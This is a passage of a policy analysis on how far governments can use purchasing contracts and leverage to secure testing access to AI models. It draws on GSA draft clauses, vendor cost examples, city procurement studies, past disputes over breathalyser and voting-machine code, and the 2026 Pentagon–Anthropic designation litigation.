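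Both groups want lighter duties for their members, and the Coalition gives no example of a developer that refused a specific request. OpenAI and Microsoft, both members of the Business Software Alliance, could offer such terms if they chose. The obstacle is commercial rather than technical, so a developer might agree to them for a large enough customer. But the account is plausible for an ordinary integrator, whose contract may be worth very little to the developer.

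The agency can still do most black-box testing, because it can send questions to the finished chatbot as long as the developer keeps the service running. But it loses most of what it would need to understand a bad result, since the integrator does not have the developer's training records or internal test results. The integrator may learn that the model has changed only when the developer publishes release notes, so it cannot promise the agency 30 days' notice. If a test reveals a bias in the underlying model, the integrator can adjust its own instructions and filters but cannot retrain the model. Any penalty then falls on the integrator, and the developer loses at most a little business.

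The broken chain of contracts does less harm with open-weight models, which anyone can download, than with closed models, which include the most capable ones. A developer that publishes its weights may have no contract with the integrator, but the integrator has the weights, so it could let a tester fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards or study its internal activity without asking the developer. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers, and ACT asked GSA to exempt those that do not host a service.

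Congress may have made it harder still to extend testing rights to subcontractors. According to the Business Software Alliance, section 1824 of the 2026 defence authorisation act will stop the Pentagon from requiring a clause in subcontracts for commercial products unless the clause is on an official list. The ban takes effect only when the Pentagon publishes that list. It does not bind GSA, but the Alliance argues that it will cover Pentagon orders placed through GSA contracts. If so, the same GSA contract could require a clause in subcontracts for a civilian agency's order but not for a Pentagon order.

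### The safe harbour that contractors asked for

The Coalition asked GSA for a safe harbour that would protect contractors from liability for breaches of the clause caused by a model provider's refusal to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. Under this proposal, a contractor would only have to make commercially reasonable efforts to obtain the information or commitments it needed from the provider.

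The safe harbour would be fair to integrators, who should not be held responsible for another company's decision, but it would make testing access worse. Only the integrator has promised the government anything, and a refusal by the developer would excuse the integrator, leaving the agency with a right that nobody had a duty to honour. Without the safe harbour, an integrator at least has a reason to choose a developer that cooperates.

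The Coalition's other suggestion is much more promising. GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accept for contractors to choose from. Developers would then owe their duties directly to the government, and integrators would no longer have to get developers to accept them. But GSA would need enough bargaining power to persuade the developers to sign.

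### How other texts compare

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making offers deeper access than GSA's clause but allows it in fewer situations. It covers systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people. When a department licenses proprietary software for such a system, it must ensure that the government keeps the right to access and test the system, including every released version of the proprietary components. The government can use this right when a specific audit, investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case requires it, and it can authorise outsiders to review the components.

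The right to test is strong when the vendor delivers software that the department can keep, but less certain when the central component is a model on a developer's own computers. The directive binds the department, which must then obtain the right by contract. A vendor that integrates another developer's model may have no right to let anyone inspect it.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI are a voluntary template for public buyers, with a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The supplier manages risks and documents the system, and the buyer can have an audit carried out. An audit can give the buyer more access to records than GSA's automated questioning does, but its purpose is to check compliance with the terms, which do not entitle the buyer to a version of the system without safeguards.

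The Department of Energy's 2026 clause leaves the most testing work to the contractor, which runs the bias tests itself. A buyer that suspects the contractor's summary is too favourable can examine its own logs, but has no express right to repeat the test.

| Text | Depth | Timing | Tester | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, March draft | Automated questioning of the production system; some filters arguably off | Any time after deployment; 15 or 30 days with a new model | Government | Government may publish its own results but need not |
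| GSA clause, June draft | Automated questioning of the production system; no duty to disclose code, weights or trade secrets | Any time after deployment | Government | No duty to publish |
| Canadian directive | The system and its proprietary components | When an audit, investigation or similar process requires it | Government or outsiders it authorises | Department publishes an impact assessment; safeguards protect proprietary material |
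| EU model clauses | Records and evidence of compliance | Supplier's checks before delivery; audits during the contract | Supplier, then the buyer or its auditor | Buyer may put basic facts in a public register |
| Energy Department clause | Summary of bias tests; logs and monitoring | Before deployment and during the contract | Contractor | Summary goes to the government on request |

American states and cities can start from the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement, a template that accompanies the AI FactSheet. Like the EU clauses, it creates no rights until a vendor signs it. An agency could also make the completed FactSheet part of the contract and hold the vendor to the figures in it. However, more than half of the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues examined contained no performance results, so the agency would often have no performance figures to enforce.

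None of these texts guarantees the access needed to test for the most dangerous abilities, such as a helpful-only model or a chance to fine-tune. Only Canada's clearly includes a right to test the vendor's proprietary components, and it was designed for decisions about benefits and permits, not for the risks of frontier models. An agency could negotiate deeper access for a particular purchase, but it would find little wording in these texts to help it do so.

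### When the contract does not mention testing

An agency that writes no testing clause usually buys on the vendor's terms. Federal rules have long required agencies to accept the licence that a software company normally offers the public, if it is lawful and meets the government's needs. Under the same rules, vendors should not generally have to supply technical information that they do not give other customers.

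Those terms can rule out the most useful tests. AI companies commonly forbid customers to reverse engineer a model or get around its safeguards, but a tester looking for jailbreaks has to try to get around them. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist who published tests in which Oracle's database performed poorly. Checking whether the housing chatbot gives correct answers would normally be safe, but trying to make it reveal other applicants' data could get the agency's account suspended unless the vendor had agreed to the attempt.

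The usual federal contract clause for commercial products lets the government inspect or test anything the contractor presents for acceptance, and demand repair or replacement if the product does not meet the contract's requirements. This right is less useful for a chatbot than for office chairs. If the contract sets no standard of accuracy, a chatbot that is often wrong may still meet its requirements. The right also centres on acceptance, and the developer may replace the model a month later. The clause does not oblige the vendor to provide testing tools, documents or a special version.

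In the long-standing version of the commercial clause, a software licence attached to the contract ranks above the paragraph on inspection, so a restriction in the licence could override even the right to inspect. GSA avoided this problem in both drafts of its AI clause by placing the clause in the highest-ranking part of the contract, above the vendor's commercial terms.

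## How much leverage buyers have

The third premise of the argument for substitution is that buyers have enough leverage to get the access they ask for. That depends on both the buyer and the request. GSA could place its testing clause above vendors' licence terms because it buys for agencies across the federal government, but a city that asks for the same clause may be refused. A vendor that is willing to let an agency question its current chatbot may still refuse to show it the next one.

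### When a vendor should say yes

A vendor has good reason to accept a testing condition when:

profit from the contract + value in winning other customers + cost of exclusion > cost of access

Exclusion can harm a company beyond the lost contract, for example if other agencies stop buying from it too. Granting access can lead to delay, leaks and bad test results, and can set a precedent, since other customers may ask for the same access.

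Suppose a developer is bidding to supply an agency with a chatbot built on its own model. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer expects $3 million in profit from the contract, plus $2 million from customers who will trust a product that the agency uses. If it loses the bid because it refused a test, it expects to lose another $1 million in sales to other agencies. Agreeing to the test is therefore worth $6 million. The agency could make either of two demands:

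| Cost to the developer (invented figures) | Black-box testing of the product on sale | 30 days with an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and staff time | $0.1 million for staff time | $30 million, if release waits 30 days and the model would earn $1 million a day |
| Leaks | Nothing, since any customer can send the same questions | $10 million, for a 1% chance of losing $1 billion |
| Bad results | $0.5 million, for a 10% chance of losing $5 million in sales | $3 million, for a 5% chance of another 60 days' delay |
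| Precedent | $0.4 million | $7 million |
| Total | $1 million | $50 million |

The developer should agree to black-box testing but refuse early access to the new model. Black-box testing costs the developer little because the product is already earning money and the agency would see no more of its secrets than any other paying customer. Early access puts the developer's wider business at risk, so its cost has little to do with the size of the contract. If the agency doubled its order, the developer's benefits would rise by $3 million but still fall far short of the $50 million cost.

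The agency could do more by changing how it runs the test. If it tested while the developer ran its own pre-release checks, the launch would not have to wait, which would save $30 million. If its testers also worked on the developer's computers, and this cut the chance of a leak to 0.1%, the expected cost of leaks would fall to $1 million. The total cost would then be $11 million, which a larger contract could cover. Several developers have let CAISI test unreleased models without selling it anything, so the cost must sometimes be low enough, or the other benefits large enough, for them to agree.

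### Federal contracts beside developers' revenue

The best-known federal AI contract was small relative to the company's revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The government cancelled it in 2026 during a dispute over military use of the company's models (Minevich, 2026, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That is about $90 million a day, so the full value of the agreement equalled little more than two days' revenue.

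Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The dispute probably lowered that share, since the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. But the share would have been small anyway. If the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in the first half of 2026, the payment would have been about 1.2% of the company's revenue for those six months.

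Private customers matter far more to Anthropic. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. At $100 million a year, the Pentagon would have been a large customer but far from the largest. The top five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $800 million each. If any customer can insist on unusual access, it is probably one of those five.

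Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the federal government. The government might therefore put more pressure on Anthropic by setting conditions on the models these companies may offer federal customers than by setting conditions in Anthropic's own contracts.

The revenue figures also give a rough idea of what a delayed release might cost. Anthropic takes in about $2.7 billion every 30 days on average. Delaying a new model by 30 days would cost it only part of that, because customers would keep using the older ones. An agreement the size of the Pentagon's could easily make up for a loss of 1% of that revenue ($27 million), but not 10% ($270 million). Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, but a contract worth a few million dollars could not cover either.

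Other leading developers are no more dependent on such contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024.

### Selling to the government for a dollar

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google followed with an offer of 47 cents per agency. The companies will not profit from these contracts themselves, but they presumably hope that federal staff will get used to the products and that agencies will later pay full price.

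Agencies have some leverage over a company that wants federal staff to use its product, because the company has a reason to accept conditions. Allowing a black-box test would be a small concession in return for that exposure. But a nominal price, such as a dollar, weakens remedies such as withholding payment, because the company would lose almost no money.

### What exclusion can cost

Exclusion can cost a company far more than the contract it loses. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes court filings in which Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work at risk. He said the company as a whole could lose "multiple billions of dollars", depending on how broadly other customers interpreted those actions.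 Anthropic was asking a court to block the actions, so it had reason to emphasise the harm. But Deccan Chronicle reports that Anthropic also warned investors in its later prospectus that the government's attitude could affect its relationships with commercial customers.

The government went much further than choosing another supplier when it labelled Anthropic a risk to the supply chain, because private companies then had to consider whether they could keep using its products. If every exclusion put so much business at risk, even a demand for 30 days with an unreleased model might succeed. But when an agency rejects one bid because the bidder refused a test, the bidder loses that sale and perhaps some goodwill, and most of its other customers never hear about it.

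Some developers also depend on the government more than others. SpaceX, which now builds AI models as well as rockets, told investors that strong relationships with federal agencies were critical to its business. The government may therefore have more influence over SpaceX than its spending on the company's AI alone would give it. But that influence would be hard to use through ordinary purchasing rules, because a contract to launch satellites gives an agency no obvious need to test a chatbot.

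The federal government has enough leverage as a customer to get black-box tests of products already on sale, and GSA's final clause suggests that it can write such tests into standard contract terms. Its spending alone gives it much less power to demand early access to frontier models. Whether it can use its other powers to get that access does not depend on how much it buys.

### Alternatives and switching costs

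A buyer also needs other vendors it can turn to. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes a Pentagon agreement with eight AI vendors for classified work and says that using several vendors prevents lock-in. This should also help when one company refuses a test that the others accept. If seven vendors agree to a black-box test, the eighth will find it hard to explain why it can't.

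Having several vendors gives an agency much less leverage when a demand is burdensome for all of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each has its own reasons to guard an unreleased model, so they could all refuse the same demand without coordinating. A smaller developer trying to enter the federal market might accept, but the agency would have to decide whether the test was worth using a weaker model.

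The buyer has the most leverage before it signs. After that, staff learn to use the product and build their work around it. If replacing it would cost $500,000, the vendor can safely refuse any test that the buyer values at less than that. Three of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted the terms they had negotiated, but only after the product was in use and problems had appeared.

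How easily a city can leave a vendor varies widely. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. But six employees in the study described struggling to switch off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities relied on. The features had arrived under existing contracts, so the cities had no new purchase to attach conditions to.

### What small buyers get

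Many cities never bargain over AI. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI technologies without formal bidding. Staff sign up for free services, pay with a city purchasing card, accept donations or use a contract that another government has already negotiated. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5.

Cities often let staff make purchases below a certain price without central review because they assume the most expensive projects are the riskiest. This works badly for AI. One employee, for example, used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. In some cities, the people responsible for overseeing AI did not know which AI tools their colleagues were using. When a tool costs less than the threshold, the city generally accepts the vendor's terms as written and doesn't ask for a right to test.

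Cities that asked for information often failed to get it. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to answer questions in bidding documents or complete AI FactSheets. Three employees said vendors refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups. A vendor that already had good figures would lose little by sharing them, so a refusal suggests that the figures were bad, that nobody had measured them, or that the vendor didn't think the city's business was worth the effort.

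Cities' weak leverage came partly from inside their own governments. One IT director, whose city required an AI review before any purchase, rejected a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere lacked the authority to do this, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A city can fix this without more money by giving its reviewers the authority to reject products.

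We can't estimate how often vendors refuse from this study, because the researchers found their seven cities through personal contacts and did not interview vendors. The interviews ended in June 2024, when many cities were only beginning to write rules for AI. The sample also over-represented large cities, so the typical American city may have even less leverage than the study suggests.

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed ten public employees and nine people who worked for vendors, and scored the 39 completed FactSheets for how much useful information they contained. Sixteen forms received the highest score on intended use and its limits, while 22 received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" and did not describe them further.

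The vendors had some understandable reasons for saying so little. Several worried that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything they sent to a government, and one called its methods "our edge". These concerns make access harder to secure, but they apply much more to a public form than to a confidential test. A vendor that won't publish its accuracy figures might still let a buyer measure accuracy privately, especially if the buyer can protect the results from disclosure.

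Other vendors were integrators and did not know what data the developer had used to train the model, so more bargaining power over them would not have helped. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees. A city's business can matter a great deal to a company of that size, so cities probably have the most leverage over the companies that can offer the least access to the underlying model.

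### A college that could see only the scores

A buyer with little leverage may have to work around a system that it can't change. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a public college in Ontario. The college uses an early warning system to predict which students are unlikely to finish their courses, so that advisers can contact them. It bought a platform that chose the type of model automatically, and its staff could see little of how the platform worked.

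The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they trained a replica on the college's records. They then tried six ways of making the replica's predictions fairer without changing the replica itself. Five worked mainly by adjusting its scores or the decisions based on them, while the sixth also used the college's own data on students. They measured the results on 42,138 student records kept out of training.

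Two of the six methods widened the gap between international and domestic students. Before the changes, the system predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. One method raised the first figure to 92.1% and lowered the second to 71.3%. Under the other, the share of unsuccessful international students whom the system had wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%, so it missed many more who needed help.

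Both methods had treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, although the system's predictions already favoured them. When the researchers set the first method to help the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, the gap narrowed. So part of the failure came from a poor choice that the college could have corrected without the vendor.

A third method brought the groups much closer together, but it flagged about half of all students, and the researchers estimated that advisers could handle only 8% to 25%. The other three methods mostly made modest changes or none, though one greatly increased the number of struggling students the system missed when applied to gender.

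The study did not compare the college with one that could retrain its model, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a cooperative vendor would have helped. Some conflict between measures of fairness is mathematically unavoidable when groups succeed at different rates. But the researchers found the unequal errors using only the system's scores and the college's own records. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that looking inside a model adds little when the task is to measure bias. A buyer with little leverage may be able to use black-box access and its own good records to find a problem, but have no way to make the vendor fix it.

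### Buyers who don't know how to test

A buyer that wins the right to test may still not know how to use it. A privacy specialist interviewed by Johnson and colleagues described asking vendors for a standard statistical measure of performance. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she asked. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. Templates for buying AI generally leave each city to decide how much accuracy is acceptable.

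Some cities evaluate AI systems without the vendor's help. One wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor supplied neither evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so city staff developed their own measures and monitored the system. Four of the 19 interviewees said they had evaluated products on their own. Seven thought that monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job, even though a vendor has little incentive to report that its product works badly.

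Lack of skill also weakens the buyer's bargaining position. A city that can't interpret a bad test result is unlikely to cancel a contract because of one. An experienced vendor will know this and may readily sign a testing clause that it expects the city never to use. The number of contracts with testing rights is therefore a poor measure of how much testing buyers can do.

### Pooled buying and shared templates

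Small buyers can gain leverage by acting together. Suppose, as in the invented example above, that each city contract earns a vendor $50,000 in profit and a black-box test would cost the vendor $1 million. Counting only profit, the vendor should refuse the test if only one city asks for it. If 40 cities buy together and accept the results of a single test, their contracts earn the vendor $2 million in profit, so it should agree. This works because testing a product once costs about the same however many cities use the results.

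Pooling would do much less to secure early access to a new model. Even at the reduced cost of $11 million, more than 220 such cities would have to join before the developer's profit exceeded the cost. At $50 million, more than 1,000 would have to join. Those cities would also have to agree on what to test and all be prepared to refuse to buy.

American governments have so far done more to share paperwork than to combine their purchases. The GovAI Coalition has grown to more than 600 public organisations, and Kuehnert and colleagues report that vendors generally have to complete its FactSheet to join or sell to member agencies. This requirement gives buyers leverage, since it has led companies to fill in a form they might have ignored from a single city. But the coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

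The coalition's templates, including its vendor agreement, save each city from having to draft its own terms, and they may make a request for testing seem more normal. They do not make any city's contract more valuable to the vendor. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important, so a vendor that objects to the testing clause can try to persuade each city to leave it out.

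Many cities "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, and they often don't reopen it to add terms about AI. Whether they get a strong right to test AI systems then depends on whether the first buyer secured one.

### Testing on buyers' behalf

Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted someone else to vet AI products. The federal government has begun to do this for its own agencies through USAi, a platform that GSA launched in 2025. GSA says staff can use it to explore leading models before their agencies decide what to buy. These staff don't have to sign a contract before they can try a product, which was a problem city staff described. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using the platform, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

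CAISI joined the effort in March 2026 by signing a memorandum of understanding with GSA. CAISI will provide tools and advice on methods, while GSA evaluates models and tests them by hand on the kinds of work federal employees do. GSA says the two will also write guidelines and checklists other agencies can use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they will help agencies measure performance once a system is in use.

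Central testing is a sensible answer to the shortage of skill, because CAISI's specialists can develop a good test once and dozens of agencies can use it. It could also make vendors more willing to cooperate, since answering one expert team takes less work than answering a separate request from every agency.

It adds much less to buyers' leverage. Neither announcement mentions any new duty on vendors. The guidelines will cover "pre-deployment" assessments, but here that means before an agency starts using a system, which may be long after the developer has released it. The aim is to find out how well models perform and how secure they are in federal work. A developer could cooperate fully with USAi and still refuse to show GSA an unreleased model.

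GSA also plans to start charging for USAi, which was free at launch, according to GovWin IQ. A small agency might then skip the platform and sign up directly for a cheap chatbot. Cities could use the guidelines if GSA and CAISI publish them. But USAi serves federal agencies, so a city would still have to persuade the vendor to let it run the tests.

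## What a government can do when a vendor refuses

The fourth premise of the argument for substitution is that a government can overcome a refusal. Leverage makes refusals rarer, but some vendors will still refuse. The government can then accept the refusal, bar the vendor from all government business, or choose a response in between. Harsher responses do the vendor more harm, but they also tend to end the relationship that a test depends on.

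### Six responses, from mild to severe

Suppose an agency wants to put ten thousand questions to its housing chatbot overnight, and the vendor refuses.

The agency can accept weaker terms, such as a demonstration or a summary of the vendor's own tests. This keeps the chatbot running at no initial cost. But the agency doesn't get to test the system, and the vendor learns that it can get weaker terms by refusing.

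A government can buy from another vendor that allows testing, which is fairly easy before the agency awards the contract and harder once staff depend on the chatbot. This is enough for a buyer who only wants a reliable chatbot, but it doesn't show what the first vendor's model can do, and that vendor keeps selling the model to other customers.

If the contract includes a right to test, the agency can withhold payment until the vendor complies. This is the most promising of the milder steps, since the vendor can get its money by allowing the test. But it puts little pressure on a vendor that charges only a dollar, and the vendor may suspend the service in response. The agency can also terminate the contract. American federal agencies can usually do this even if the vendor has not breached it, provided they pay for the work already done. The threat of termination may persuade the vendor to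 allow a test, but carrying it out ends the agency's access to the chatbot.

The government can sue, and a court could in principle order the vendor to allow the test. But courts usually award money for a broken contract instead, and the vendor may have replaced the model before the judge rules.

The most severe response is to exclude the vendor from all government business. Every agency then loses the vendor's products, including agencies that had no complaint. Federal officials normally have to give the company notice and a chance to respond, and they may exclude it only to protect the government, not to punish it.

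Apart from the lawsuit, the stronger responses produce access only while they are still threats, because a vendor has much less reason to cooperate once the government has terminated its contract or excluded it. The government therefore needs a threat whose consequences it can bear, and the vendor has to believe that the government will carry it out.

### Minnesota sues for a breathalyser's source code

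Minnesota sued a vendor over access and got much of what it wanted. Its police used the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath-testing machine made by CMI of Kentucky. Drivers charged with drunk driving asked to see the machine's source code, in case errors in it had produced false readings. The state replied that it did not have the code, and CMI refused to hand it over.

In 2007 Minnesota's public safety commissioner asked the state supreme court to block a judge's order to produce the code. The court declined, citing the state's contract with CMI, which assigned to the state the rights in copyrightable material that CMI created in carrying out the contract. The state now had a contractual claim to the code, which judges wanted to see.

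Minnesota sued CMI, the maker of its breath-alcohol testing machine, in federal court in 2008 for breach of contract and copyright infringement. The judge approved a settlement in 2009. It let experts for drunk-driving defendants examine the machine's source code, but the electronic version stayed at CMI's offices in Kentucky, and the experts had to keep what they saw confidential. In 2012 the Minnesota Supreme Court, in *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Minnesota*, upheld a finding that the machine's readings were generally reliable, except in some cases where it had reported that a driver gave too little breath.

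The state sued as a customer and obtained deeper access than any American contract text for AI clearly provides. But its circumstances were unusually favourable. It had a written claim to the code, and it could have lost drunk-driving prosecutions if it failed to produce it. That pressure came from defendants and judges, and an agency dissatisfied with a chatbot would face nothing like it. Because the parties settled, the federal court never decided exactly what the contract entitled the state to see.

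The case also took a long time. More than a year passed between the lawsuit and the settlement, and another three years passed before the final ruling on what the experts found. That delay was tolerable for a machine that police used for many years, but an AI developer might replace its model several times in the same period.

### One voting-machine company in two states

The voting machine maker Sequoia Voting Systems submitted to independent testing in California in 2007 but threatened legal action to prevent it in New Jersey in 2008.

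In New Jersey's presidential primary in February 2008, some Sequoia voting machines recorded party turnout figures that did not match the votes cast. The clerk of Union County planned to send machines to Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University. In March, Sequoia emailed Felten to warn that this would violate the county's licence agreement. It added that it had hired lawyers to stop any "non-compliant analysis" and would also act against the publication of reports on how its software behaved. The county dropped the plan, even though it already had the machines.

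A court order made possible the test that the customer had been unable to get. A group of voters and activists had sued the state over its voting machines in 2004, and the judge ordered access to the machines and their source code for the plaintiffs' experts, led by another Princeton computer scientist, Andrew Appel. Their report, published in October 2008, found that someone with access to a machine could install vote-stealing software in about seven minutes.

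California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had a much stronger position because counties there could use only voting systems that the state had approved, and she could withdraw approval. In 2007 she ordered a review of the systems in use. University of California researchers attacked the machines and read the source code of three vendors, including Sequoia. They found serious weaknesses in all three systems. Bowen withdrew approval from each and then restored it with new security conditions. A fourth company, Election Systems & Software, supplied one of its systems too late for the review. Bowen also withdrew approval from that system, which later went through its own review.

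The difference was probably how much Sequoia stood to lose. A county clerk was asking for a test that the licence appeared to forbid, while Bowen could bar any vendor that refused from selling anywhere in the state. Her power came from election law, not a contract, so California is better evidence that a legal requirement works than that a purchasing condition does. Her approach also worked partly because governments buy almost all voting machines. An AI developer that lost California's government business would still have nearly all of its customers.

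### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most severe recent response to a vendor's refusal came in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over what the military could use the company's Claude models for. The dispute was not about testing, but it shows how far the US government will go when a vendor rejects a contract term, and how far the courts will let it.

The two sides had agreed on some things, including testing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before the military used it. They gave the model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its responses with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

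In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove the restrictions in its terms for military customers and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put language similar to "all lawful uses" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

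Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide its models without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

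The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, also argued that the company might alter or disable its models if it disapproved of an operation. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. It said it could not access a model once the military had installed it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

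The Pentagon could have accepted that offer. Instead, on February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a possible new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

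### Which court decided what

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. A judge in San Francisco blocked one, along with the wider ban. The appeals court in Washington later declined to suspend the other while it considered the case. News reports have sometimes confused the two designations. CIO Dive, for example, reported in spring 2026 that federal judges had backed the designation the month before, as if there were only one and the appeals court had upheld it.

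| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law about sabotage by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly |
| Other measures challenged | The ban on use by federal agencies and the ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
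| Rulings | Blocked the measures on March 26; ruled them unlawful on August 27 | Declined to suspend the designation on April 8; upheld it 2–1 on September 25 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 applies to covert acts such as sabotage, not to open disagreement about contract terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, but objected to everything it did beyond that.

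The majority in Washington read the 2018 law differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, reports that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the military cannot use the same version for ever. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

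Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts, and that it did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The designation under the 2018 law remained in force at the start of December 2026, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was expected to appeal. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing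 on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the dispute suggests about a refused test

If the September ruling stands, the government could try to exclude a developer that refuses a test, as the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said the reason for that exclusion was Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The Pentagon could call a testing term essential too. It would still have to connect the refusal to a risk the law covers, but that might be easier than it was with Anthropic. Testing is one of the main ways to detect tampering with a model, and an agency could plausibly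 say it cannot trust a model it isn't allowed to examine.

The threat would be serious. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic but did not get the term it wanted, and seven months later the company was still fighting in court. The government also lost some of the access it already had, because GSA immediately suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, where agencies had been able to try them out. In a dispute over testing, the same punishment would have left those agencies less able to test the models than before.

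The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. A government that wants a vendor's next model this much will struggle to convince the vendor that a ban would last.

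The designation may have helped testing mainly by setting an example. Tillipman notes that OpenAI promised to comply with the June executive order on voluntary testing within days of its signing, and that Anthropic also welcomed the order. She thinks this was partly because every other frontier developer had watched what happened to Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, about two months after the designation. Her explanation is plausible but difficult to prove, because developers may have had other reasons to sign. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive called the new agreements "a form of political insurance" for businesses choosing an AI vendor, so signing could also reassure private customers. OpenAI had been working with the government's testers since 2024, and Meta took longer to sign than the others. Anthropic was designated even though it also had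 a testing agreement.

Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, might have worked better. The Act could have forced Anthropic to keep supplying its models if the courts accepted that use of it. But the government would have been using a statutory power, not its buying power as a customer. Nobody has established that the Act could compel a developer to give testers access to a model.

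### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In June 2026, within days of the executive order on voluntary testing, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to Tillipman, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

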